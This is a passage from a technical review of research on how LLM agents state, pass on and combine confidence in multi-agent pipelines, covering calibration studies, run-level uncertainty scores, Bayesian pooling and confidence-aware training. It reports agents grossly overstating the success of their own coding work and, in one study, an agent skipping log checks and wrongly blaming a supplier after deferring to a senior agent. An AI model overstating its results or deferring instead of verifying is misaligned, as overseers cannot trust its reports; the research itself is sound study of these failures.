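| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On the same questions, Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities were almost calibrated, but the confidence it stated in words was far too high. On four easier tests, the difference between the two calibration errors was mostly near zero or negative, so we can't conclude that these models' stated confidence is always the worse choice.

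The accuracy figures may be somewhat too low because Karmakar and Chatterjee scored only the first character of each response. They show that, on another test, this method marked most correct answers wrong when the prompt asked the model to reason first. If the MMLU-Pro averages include such a prompt, the scoring method accounts for part of the gap. They also report a more basic obstacle to passing on confidence. On three of the five tests, Mistral-7B almost never produced a number that a program could read when given one wording of the task.

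Larger models are overconfident too, at least about long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro to three models at or near the frontier in early 2026. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the work began, when it saw only the task and the code, or afterward, when it saw the finished change. It could never run the tests. The second case resembles a handoff, in which B receives A's result and has to judge it.

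| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made after seeing the finished work were no better at separating successes from failures than those made beforehand, and perhaps slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the judge more confident. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45 per cent chance of success before starting a task because the fix depended on an exact setting name it couldn't look up. The judge that saw the finished change estimated 82 per cent, but the change failed. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC for individual models could be due to chance.

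The direction of the error can reverse during a run. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success partway through, the average for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58 per cent at the first quarter, which was 31 points too high, to 17 per cent at the third quarter, which was ten points too low. Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. A correction fitted to estimates from one stage may therefore make estimates from another stage worse.

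Asking the judge to look for bugs instead of asking whether the change was correct reduced overconfidence from 38 to 26 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 34 to 21 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates almost equally for correct and incorrect changes. Fitting a correction curve to the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because, with an AUROC of only 0.58, a good correction mostly moves the estimates toward the base rate of 35 per cent. For the other two models, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates more for incorrect changes, so it may have added some information, though the difference could be due to chance.

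All three models now have successors, and the tasks were hard enough that most attempts failed, so the figures don't indicate how well a current model would judge a reading from a certificate. They do suggest how large an error could pass down the chain. If A stated 0.73 and was right 35 per cent of the time, B's and C's probabilities would be 23 and 16 percentage points too high, even if both agents calculated correctly.

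*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* tested how such bias affects a pair of agents. The agents had partial information and exchanged messages over several rounds, first in a simple artificial setting and then in a maze they had to solve together. Exchanging probabilities worked better than exchanging proposed actions as long as the probabilities stayed calibrated. When the probabilities were biased, the advantage could disappear, and correcting the bias afterwards consistently improved the decisions. Other researchers have tried to remove the bias through training, including in chains of three and four handoffs.

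### Vanishing uncertainty in a simple relay

A relay, in which one agent answers and the next repeats the answer, should be the easiest case for passing on confidence. The claim stays the same, so the same confidence should apply to both agents' answers, with no need for the law of total probability.

*Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests a handoff in which a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models and three kinds of task: questions answered from memory, estimates of magnitudes, and tasks that require a tool. The subagent's uncertainty and the orchestrator's were only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. The paper calls this weakening of the signal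 "vanishing uncertainty".

Because the content was fixed, rewording or changes to the answer can't explain why the orchestrator's uncertainty differed. More likely, the estimators measure something different at the second agent. An orchestrator that has to repeat "60 °C" from a message can be almost certain which characters to write next. Its token probabilities then reflect confidence in copying, while A's reflected doubt about a blurred digit. In Xia and colleagues' terms, the object of concern has changed from the pump to the message.

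An engineer who monitors only the last agent in a pipeline could therefore see high confidence however doubtful the source was. The result concerns uncertainty that researchers measure from each agent's own behaviour. It doesn't cover a number that A writes into the message, which the orchestrator can repeat along with the rating. The weak correlation also doesn't show that the orchestrator was overconfident, because correlation doesn't measure calibration. In this result, the second agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to the first agent's, which is also a reason to collect the value where the doubt arises.

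### Scores for a whole run

Several methods collect uncertainty at each step and combine it into a score for the run. Shi and colleagues object that most such work estimates the uncertainty of a whole run without establishing how uncertainty passes from one component to the next. Their criticism largely applies to four of the best-known methods, SAUP, UProp, RUPA and UMAS.

*Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SAUP, a method that weights each step's uncertainty value according to the agent's situation at that point. A step at which the agent has strayed from its task can then count for more than a routine one. The weights come from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. Zhao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 20 per cent. The weighting model needs labelled examples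 from the domain where the agent will work, so a developer can't apply it to a new kind of task without them.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates a step's uncertainty into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. It defines the inherited part as mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce the uncertainty about the present one. Suppose an agent reads the blurred certificate as 60 °C half the time and as 80 °C the other half, and its conclusion follows directly from the reading. Given either reading, the conclusion is certain, so the step has no uncertainty of its own. Before the reading, the two possible conclusions are equally likely, so the step inherits one bit of uncertainty.

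Computing this exactly would require trying every path the agent could take. UProp draws several possible decisions at each step, follows one of them, and repeats this until the run ends. It then estimates the inherited part from how much the alternatives at the previous step differ in meaning from the decision taken. The later decision doesn't appear in the final formula, so if the site never gets hot and the pump suits it at either rating, the estimate still rises with the disagreement about the rating, even though the true mutual information is zero. Duan and colleagues nevertheless report AUROC gains of 2.3 to 11 per cent over methods designed for single answers, with models such as GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs many samples and complete runs, and a developer can't freely repeat runs whose actions have real effects.

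*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RUPA, a method that uses a graph to connect each step to related earlier ones, instead of assuming that it depends mainly on the one before. The graph has seven kinds of relation, such as repeating an action, continuing a line of reasoning or responding to an error message. The agent's own steps start with an uncertainty based on token probabilities, and tool results start with one based on visible problems, such as a failed command or an empty response. RUPA then averages the uncertainty of the connected earlier steps, giving older ones less weight, and adds this average to the current step's uncertainty.

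A preliminary test shows why such a method might help. On airline customer-service tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's verbalized confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.485, about chance. The probability of the generated text had an AUROC of 0.205, which is far below chance, although Ma, Cao and colleagues describe both results as close to random. An AUROC this low means that failed runs tended to have more probable text than successful ones. An agent that repeats the same useless action could produce this pattern, and the researchers found a great deal of repetition in failed runs.

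They also compared RUPA with SAUP, UProp and Tracer, another method for scoring agent runs. The table gives the average AUROC over three benchmarks for three of the six models they used.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.711 |
| SAUP | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.761 |
| UProp | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.721 |
| Tracer | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.743 |
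| RUPA | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.780 |

Every method that uses the run's history did better than entropy alone, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With the two Qwen models, even RUPA would rank a failed run as safer than a successful one about a third of the time.

*UMAS* is the only one of the four designed for several agents. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply it to systems in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. An answer's confidence is the logarithm of its probability, which is negative and gets closer to zero as the model becomes surer. When an agent revises its answer, the method compares the agent's previous confidence with that of the agents it has just read. If the other agents were more confident, the method gives more weight to the new answer's confidence, and if they were less confident, it gives more weight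 to the previous confidence.

For example, suppose an agent's confidence was −20, it read an answer with a confidence of −10, and its revised answer has a confidence of −8. The relative difference is (−10 + 20)/(−20) = −0.5. The method converts this to a weight of 0.62 for the revised answer's confidence, so the agent's updated confidence is 0.38 × (−20) + 0.62 × (−8), or about −12.5. UMAS averages these updated values across all agents and all rounds to get one score for the system.

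With Llama 4 Scout, the average AUROC over five tests and two arrangements of agents was 0.749, compared with 0.630 for the best method that scored only final outputs. More than half of that gain came from averaging over the whole run, since a version without the weighting reached 0.703. The weighting treats a confident peer as a credible one, which is doubtful, because an agent that copies a confidently wrong peer gets a high score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is a heuristic and can't detect truth.

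The people and programs that use these scores are mostly outside the conversation between agents. SAUP and UProp produce a value that a person or program can use to decide whether to trust a run. UMAS computes its score from the probabilities of answers that the agents have already given, and its developers use it to detect wrong answers and choose among candidates. RUPA can flag a run that is likely to fail before the run ends. When the agent proposes several next actions, a program can also use RUPA to take the one with the lowest risk, without the agent having to read or interpret the score. *PropUQ-MAS* comes closest to a handoff, since its value belongs to a particular message and is available as soon as the agent has written it. Liu and colleagues intend it for programs that stop a run, replan it or send a message to a verifier.

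A developer could write any of these scores into B's instructions, but B would have trouble using most of them. UProp's score is an entropy, RUPA's is a weighted sum, and B couldn't tell from a UMAS value of −12.5 how likely an answer is to be right. Someone would first have to compare past scores with outcomes and convert each score to a probability. That conversion would stay accurate only while later runs resembled the earlier ones and the agents selected their claims in the same way.

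## How a receiving agent should combine the confidence it is given

An agent that receives a calibrated 0.8 should treat it as evidence and work out how far to move its own probability. Copying the 0.8 would ignore whatever the receiver knows and the sender didn't, such as another agent's reading, the ratings that such pumps usually have, or the sender's past mistakes.

### Two agents who each report 0.8

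Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true, as judged before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, the receiving agent can multiply their likelihood ratios.

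Suppose A reads the pump's certificate and a second agent reads a separate test report. Both agents report 60 °C to B with confidence 0.8. Each 0.8 is already a posterior, so B has to divide out the prior to find what each agent learned. If both agents started from a prior of 0.5, the prior odds were 1 and each document had a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined odds are 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability is 16/17, or about 0.94.

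The prior might be 0.2, for example, if the maker sells the pump with five equally common ratings. The prior odds are then 1/4, and each agent needed a likelihood ratio of 16 to reach 0.8, which is odds of 4. The combined odds are 1/4 × 16 × 16 = 64, which gives a probability of 0.985. A lower prior leads to a higher result because each agent needed stronger evidence to reach 0.8. With five possible ratings, two agents who err independently would rarely report the same wrong one.

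With a prior of 0.9, each agent's evidence must have counted against the claim, since it lowered the probability to 0.8. Two such reports together lower it to 0.64.

If both agents read the same blurred certificate, and the blur is the only reason for doubt, the second report adds nothing.

| What B knows about the two reports of 0.8 | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, prior 0.5 | 0.94 |
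| Independent evidence, prior 0.2 | 0.985 |
| Independent evidence, prior 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Same certificate | 0.8 |

B therefore can't combine the reports from the numbers alone. It also needs to know which sources the agents shared and what prior they started from. B's own prior may differ from theirs. If A started from 0.5 and reports 0.8, but B has good reason to start from 0.2, A's report alone should bring B only to odds of 1/4 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 0.5.

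Counting one source twice can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that acting on a wrong rating costs €1,000 and rereading the certificate costs €100. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected loss from acting is €200, so B should reread. If B wrongly treats two readings of one certificate as independent, its confidence rises to 0.94 and the expected loss appears to be only €59, so B skips a check that was worth making. Ma and colleagues' taxonomy of workplace risks calls this mistake "false corroboration". In their illustration, three departments approve a purchase on the basis of the same dashboard, and the record shows three independent confirmations. It isn't one of the five risks they simulated.

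### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Most pairs of agents are neither fully independent nor fully redundant. Suppose there are two possible ratings, both equally likely beforehand, and each agent reports the right one 80 per cent of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ and they agree, the probability that they are right is:

P = (0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

This gives 0.94 when ρ is 0, 0.86 when it is 0.5, and 0.8 when it is 1.

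B may not know ρ, and may want a simple rule. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

A linear pool, which is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, is correct if the receiving agent should go by exactly one of two agents and doesn't know which. This might happen if the two agents assumed different models of pump. Each agent's weight is then the probability that it is the one to go by. However, the linear pool doesn't accumulate evidence, so two reports of 0.8 give 0.8 even when they rest on separate documents.

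The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. If L is the logarithm of the odds and L₀ is its value for the prior, a general version for a true-or-false claim is:

L = L₀ + w₁(L₁ − L₀) + w₂(L₂ − L₀)

Setting both weights to 1 gives Bayes' rule for independent evidence. Setting both to ½ counts two agents who agree as one. Weights between ½ and 1 suit evidence that partly overlaps. For example, if two agents each report 0.8, the prior is 0.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.35, weights of about 0.71 give the correct combined confidence of 0.88.

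The choice of rule matters more when the agents disagree. Suppose the prior is 0.5, one agent reports 0.95 and the other reports 0.5. The linear pool with equal weights gives 0.73, and the logarithmic pool with weights of ½ gives 0.81. If the evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.95, because the second agent's report matches the prior and so adds no evidence. Both pools give lower figures because they average in the 0.5 as if it were a reason for doubt.

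But the logarithmic pool handles extreme confidences poorly. A confidence of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so it overrides what all the other agents report. A receiver should cap such values, since even a long run of correct claims can't justify certainty.

A receiving agent can weight votes by confidence by converting each confidence to odds. Suppose one agent reports a rating of 60 °C with confidence 0.9, two others report 80 °C with confidence 0.6 each, and no other rating is possible. The first report gives odds of 9 to 1 for 60 °C, and each of the others gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for 80 °C. With equal priors and independent evidence, the combined odds of 60 °C are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the receiving agent should favor 60 °C. This holds only if the first agent's 0.9 is accurate.

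### Correcting a sender's confidence from its record

If the confident agent's record shows that its claims at 0.9 are right only 60 per cent of the time, B should replace 0.9 with 0.6 before combining it with anything. With a prior of 0.5, this lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.5. In the vote above, the probability of 60 °C falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the majority wins. Two independent reports of 0.9 from such senders would justify a combined probability of 0.69 instead of 0.99.

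B needs a fairly long record to make this correction. The table shows how uncertain the true share of correct claims remains when 60 per cent of the recorded claims were right.

| Recorded claims at 0.9 | Correct | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 370 | 222 | about 55% to 65% |

These claims must all have been made at 0.9, so a sender that uses ten different values needs a record ten times as long. Fitting one curve to all the values reduces this requirement. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a straight line from the stated log-odds to the log-odds of being correct, so it has only two numbers to estimate. Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected value never falls as the stated value rises, and generally needs more data.

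When B has only a short record of past claims, it can adjust the stated confidence part of the way toward the observed accuracy. For instance, it can start as if it had already seen ten claims at 0.9, nine of them correct. If six of ten actual claims at 0.9 are correct, its estimate is (9 + 6)/20 = 0.75. If 60 of 100 are correct, its estimate is 69/110, or about 0.63.

The recorded claims must also come from the same model, prompt and selection method as the new ones. Someone has to find out which recorded claims were correct, which may take more work than the rest of the process.

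A record of individual accuracy doesn't show which agents fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a template for estimating the correlation between agents' errors as well, by running several agents on tasks with known answers. The paper recommends it for rough checks rather than precise prediction.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and learn how receivers respond to correct and incorrect senders. Their method, IE-Prop, starts with the log-odds that the receiver is wrong, judged from the receiver's own uncertainty. It then adds an adjustment for each message received:

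adjustment = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the estimated probability that the sender is wrong, δ₀ is the adjustment if the sender is correct, and δ₁ is the adjustment if it is wrong. A neural network estimates both adjustments from the text of the exchange. δ₁ can be negative if the receiver appears to have spotted and fixed a mistake. *PropUQ-MAS* can't represent such a correction, because under its rule a riskier input never lowers the risk of the output.

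Suppose the receiver's log-odds of error are −1, a risk of 27 per cent, and that δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 1.5. If the sender's risk is 20 per cent, the adjustment is −0.1 and the receiver's risk becomes 25 per cent. If the sender's risk is 60 per cent, the receiver's becomes 43 per cent. Averaging log-odds is an approximation, and in the first case the law of total probability would give 27 per cent instead of 25.

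Ganguly and colleagues report that IE-Prop improved AUROC by an average of about 0.05 over the established baseline in systems of four small Qwen3 agents. However, *PropUQ-MAS* outperformed IE-Prop on both mathematics and medical questions in the sequential pipeline when the agents used the largest of the three models (4 billion parameters) and the uncertainty came from token probabilities. IE-Prop needs the receiver's finished output, so it can help an engineer decide which results to recheck but can't help the receiver while it is still reading the message.

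### How communication makes agents fail together

Agents can share errors even when they read different sources, because one may have copied another's conclusion. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, using panels of agents that all answered the same question. They paired four open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with five prompt styles to create 20 agents. The most common answer became the panel's answer.

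The agents answered independently, debated, or worked in a chain, a tree or a hub. In a debate, every agent saw all the other answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw all earlier answers. In a tree, each agent above the bottom level saw two earlier answers. In a hub, one agent saw all the other answers, and the rest worked alone.

The researchers measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong together on similar questions. For agents that had different models and prompt styles and didn't communicate, the correlation was about 0.35, part of which may reflect that some questions are harder than others. Communicating in a chain added 0.18, in a debate 0.12, in a tree 0.07 and through a hub 0.01. Sharing a model added 0.10, and sharing a prompt style added 0.01. The figure for shared models deserves some caution, because leaving that factor out hardly changed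 how well the statistical model fit the data.

If two agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives a probability of 0.94 that an answer they agree on is right. These correlations lower that probability to 0.88 for agents that work separately and use different models. For two agents in a chain that share a model, it falls to 0.84, so the second agent adds little to the 0.80 from the first alone. Giving copies of one model different instructions does little to make their agreement more convincing.

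Huang and colleagues also report how often agents that were right on their own became wrong after communicating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32 per cent of such agents became wrong in a chain. Communication can't explain all of these changes, because 23 per cent also became wrong in the hub arrangement, where all agents but one still answered alone. Most of that 23 per cent is probably random variation between runs, so the chain's own effect may be closer to nine percentage points. On school mathematics, the chain made no difference to how many correct agents became wrong, and it corrected 55 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 25 per cent in the hub.

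A common way to judge a panel's answer is by its vote share, the fraction of agents that gave it. Vote share can understate the chance that an answer is right when agents work alone, because the wrong answers often scatter. An answer with 40 per cent of the votes may then be right far more than 40 per cent of the time. Vote share can also overstate that chance if agents copy each other, since a wrong answer can then attract nearly all the votes. The average calibration error of vote share was 0.195 for chains, 0.180 for independent agents and 0.146 for debates. So communication didn't always make vote share less reliable, perhaps because the extra agreement in debates offset the scattering of votes.

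Their method, CAGE-CAL, estimates the probability that a panel's answer is right by comparing two runs of the same agents on the same question, one with communication and one without. It represents each run as a graph:

- Each agent is a node that carries its confidence, its answer and whether it agreed with the majority.
- Edges between agents show whether one saw the other's answer and how often the two had succeeded or failed together on the 20 most similar training questions.
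- Further links join agents with the same model, prompt style or answer.

A neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers, and the method calculates a probability from both lists and the difference between them. The method can learn to give agreement less weight when agents agree only after communicating.

The table compares CAGE-CAL with simpler methods, averaged over five benchmarks. DiscoUQ-LLM is an earlier method that uses features of the agents' disagreement.

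| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.728 |
| A language model that judges the answers and knows the arrangement | 0.236 | 0.713 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling more than halved the calibration error but left the AUROC unchanged, while CAGE-CAL improved both. CAGE-CAL also did well on an arrangement absent from its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.822 and an ECE of 0.066. Using its confidence to choose among the five arrangements' answers to each question raised accuracy to 67.2 per cent, from 65.2 per cent when always using the best single arrangement. Choosing by vote share or token probability brought no improvement.

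Comparing against the independent run adds little to CAGE-CAL's performance. A version that used only the communicating run had an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the independent run raised it to 0.819, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the improvement came from representing the relations between agents, since a method that used only summary statistics reached 0.748. CAGE-CAL also needs training questions with known answers and a second run of the whole panel. It takes the benchmark's name as an input, which a developer working on unfamiliar questions couldn't supply.

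### The limit on what agents can learn from each other

Agents that exchange opinions about one certificate can't extract more from it than an ideal reader could. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a general version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They model a pipeline as a network in which agents see some shared evidence, possibly some evidence of their own, and messages from earlier agents. If no new evidence enters, the network's expected loss can't be lower than that of a single decision maker that sees all the evidence directly and applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

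The proof relies on agents producing their messages from the evidence and some randomness. The final action can therefore depend on the truth only through the evidence. The central decision maker could imitate the whole network, so it can always do at least as well.

Sending 0.8 along with a rating can therefore keep some of the information in the system's evidence about the pump from being lost on the way, but it can't add any. Ao and colleagues also show how large the loss is. For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between the probability based on all the evidence and the probability that the message supports.

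In the earlier example of ten certificates, A gave six ratings a confidence of 1.0 and four a confidence of 0.5. If A sends only the ratings, B's best estimate for each is the base rate of 0.8. The resulting loss is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which is the difference between the Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.10 in the earlier table. (Ao and colleagues count both outcomes of each claim, which doubles the figure.) B avoids this loss if A also sends its confidence values and they are calibrated.

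The ideal decision maker in the theorem uses its evidence perfectly. No real model does, so the theorem doesn't show that one language model is better than several. A second agent can still help by catching a mistake in the first one's reasoning, but only new evidence, such as another document or a test of the pump, can raise the limit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that evidence will help a particular agent, which may misread or ignore it.

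Ao and colleagues illustrate their results with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7 per cent correctly by itself, 43.5 per cent in a relay of three agents, and 22.5 per cent, slightly below chance, in a relay of five. But the relays were unusually restrictive. The first agent had to analyse the question without answering it, whereas most pipelines let the first agent report a conclusion. Later agents saw only the previous message, not the question.

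In a variant with 50 questions, agents passed on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. Accuracy after three stages was 75.2 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for prose on the same questions. This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of sending probabilities, because the first agent had to work out which answer was likely to be right, whereas in the prose relay it wasn't allowed to answer. A fairer comparison would let the first agent solve the question in both versions and change only how it reported the result.

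A separate test shows the value of new evidence more clearly. On questions about invented entities, which the model couldn't have learned about in training, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent. On the MMLU questions, access to Wikipedia didn't help.

### What models do with other agents' confidence

Models don't necessarily follow any of these rules, though training may change that. The models discussed next had no such training. Later experiments alter the numbers given to a trained receiver.

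In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions in pairs. After each of three rounds, each model privately stated its percentage chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add to about 100 per cent. In debates between different models, the average stated chance rose from 73 per cent in the first round to 83 per cent in the last, and in 62 per cent of debates both sides ended above 75 per cent.

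The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves under three conditions:

| What the models knew | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| The opponent is equally capable, and both sides see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Telling the models that their chance of winning was 50 per cent removed the initial overconfidence on average, but their confidence still rose as the debate went on. The third condition, in which the models could see each other's confidence, is closest to a handoff that includes a confidence estimate. On average, confidence rose almost as much in this condition as when the models couldn't see each other's numbers, even though a model has good reason to lower its own estimate when it learns that an equally capable opponent also expects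 to win.

Applying this directly to pipelines would be a mistake. The models were assigned a side to argue, and they stated their chance of winning rather than the probability that a claim was true. The prompts also described each number as a bet in dollars, which may have led the models to give something other than an honest probability. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

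In a more recent experiment, Ma and colleagues tested deference in an ordinary work process. One agent blamed an outside supplier for a service failure that internal logs showed the company had caused. A second agent could check the logs before it wrote the official report. The first agent's wrong conclusion was identical in every run, but its position in the company varied. The supplier was blamed in 1.7 per cent of the official reports when the first agent was an intern, and in 20 per cent when it was a vice-president with power over the second agent's staffing and performance reviews.

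The main difference was how often the second agent checked the claim. It opened none of the relevant records in 26 of 120 runs when the sender was the vice-president, compared with three of 120 when the sender was the intern. When it did open a record, it almost never blamed the supplier, even if the vice-president had sent the claim. It also rarely wrote something it privately disbelieved, so it seems to have accepted the claim rather than gone along with it. In terms of Bayes' rule, it treated the sender's rank as evidence and stopped looking for better evidence.

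Ma and colleagues tested what happens when agents advertise their own ability. In their contract-routing workflow, legal, commercial and general reviewers each described their capability and how long they would take, and a purchasing agent chose one to review a contract. The contract contained a clause that broke company policy, and only the legal reviewer could read the policy. In 149 of 240 runs, the purchasing agent chose the commercial or general reviewer. The general reviewer received 57 per cent of all contracts but fully identified the problem clause in only 35 per cent of its reviews, compared with 84 per cent for the legal reviewer.

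Ma and colleagues describe this as routing that can favour confidence over capability, but the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence caused the wrong choices, because they didn't vary the reviewers' confidence while keeping everything else the same. Time pressure appears to matter more. The managing agent chose wrongly in 23 of 30 baseline runs, but in only six without time pressure. In one run the researchers examined in detail, the legal reviewer's time estimate exceeded a 12-hour limit, and the managing agent turned to the general reviewer.

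The pattern of overconfidence also doesn't match the wrong choices. The commercial reviewer overstated its ability the most but received few contracts. The general reviewer's self-rating was about right on average across three defects in the contract, but this general rating was little help because finding the decisive defect required access to a policy the reviewer couldn't read.

The workflow also gave the final approver little chance to correct for a weak reviewer. The approver worked from a summary of the review, and it received information about who had done the review in only nine of the 240 runs. Without that information, it couldn't have looked up the reviewer's record, even if one had existed.

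## Training agents to send and use calibrated probabilities

The models in those debates had no training in stating or using confidence. Agents can be trained to do this when a program can check their answers and compare each stated probability with the outcome. Agent A would learn when a blurred certificate justifies a confidence of 0.8 and when only 0.5, and agent B would learn to reread the certificate when the value is low. Fan and colleagues, who proposed adding a confidence value to each report, trained agents both to state confidence and to use it. Their method, MASCAL (October 2026), builds on earlier work that trained single models to state their confidence and on experiments with confidence in debates.

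### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, and a program usually gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, however confident the model was. The model therefore loses no reward by stating a guess with high confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model states a confidence q after its answer and receives:

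reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

The model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. Deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating confidence 0 avoids the penalty completely, but the reward is only 0. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer has the highest expected reward. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer with confidence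 0 and receive a reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63.0 per cent of the time, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1 per cent, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On six other question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which was less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone but much higher than RLCR's own ECE on HotpotQA. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

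In RLCR, the model writes q as text, which has two drawbacks according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The written numbers cluster on a few values, which the model gives to both correct and wrong answers. The model also picks its digits partly at random. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model writes 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance, its expected Brier score rises by 0.04. MASCAL instead uses a readout that the same paper developed for single models.

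### Confidence in debates

A sender's well-calibrated probabilities are of little use if the receiver ignores them. Researchers have studied receivers mainly in debates where all the agents answer the same question.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, attach a confidence from 0 to 100 to every answer and tell the models to pay attention to it. Their method, ConfMAD, takes the confidence from token probabilities or from the model's own statement and corrects it with a curve fitted to earlier answers, without training the models. Each debate paired two different models. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, adding corrected token-based confidence raised the pair's accuracy from 78.3 to 83.3 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the last step, where the system picks the more confident agent's answer instead of breaking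 ties at random. But the debate itself also went better, since the accuracy of Llama's own final answers rose from 76.7 to 83.4 per cent.

The correction puts the two models' confidence scores on a common scale. Token-based confidence could be badly misleading without it. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, the correct model had the higher uncorrected confidence in only 27 of 99 disagreements after the first round, compared with 100 of 174 when Lin and Hooi applied Platt scaling. For stated confidence, the correction made little difference to this pair's accuracy on MMLU (82.9 per cent without it and 83.4 per cent with it).

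*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state and use confidence in debates. In its method, DMAD, five copies of one model debate for five rounds and state their confidence from 0 to 10. The first stage of training rewards confidence that matches correctness. In the second, the model reads other agents' answers and confidence values, and training rewards a correct revised answer and an accurate new confidence. A control version learned to revise its answers without any reward for confidence. It used the same method of choosing varied starting answers as DMAD, and scored about two percentage points lower for Qwen-2.5-7B and about one point lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

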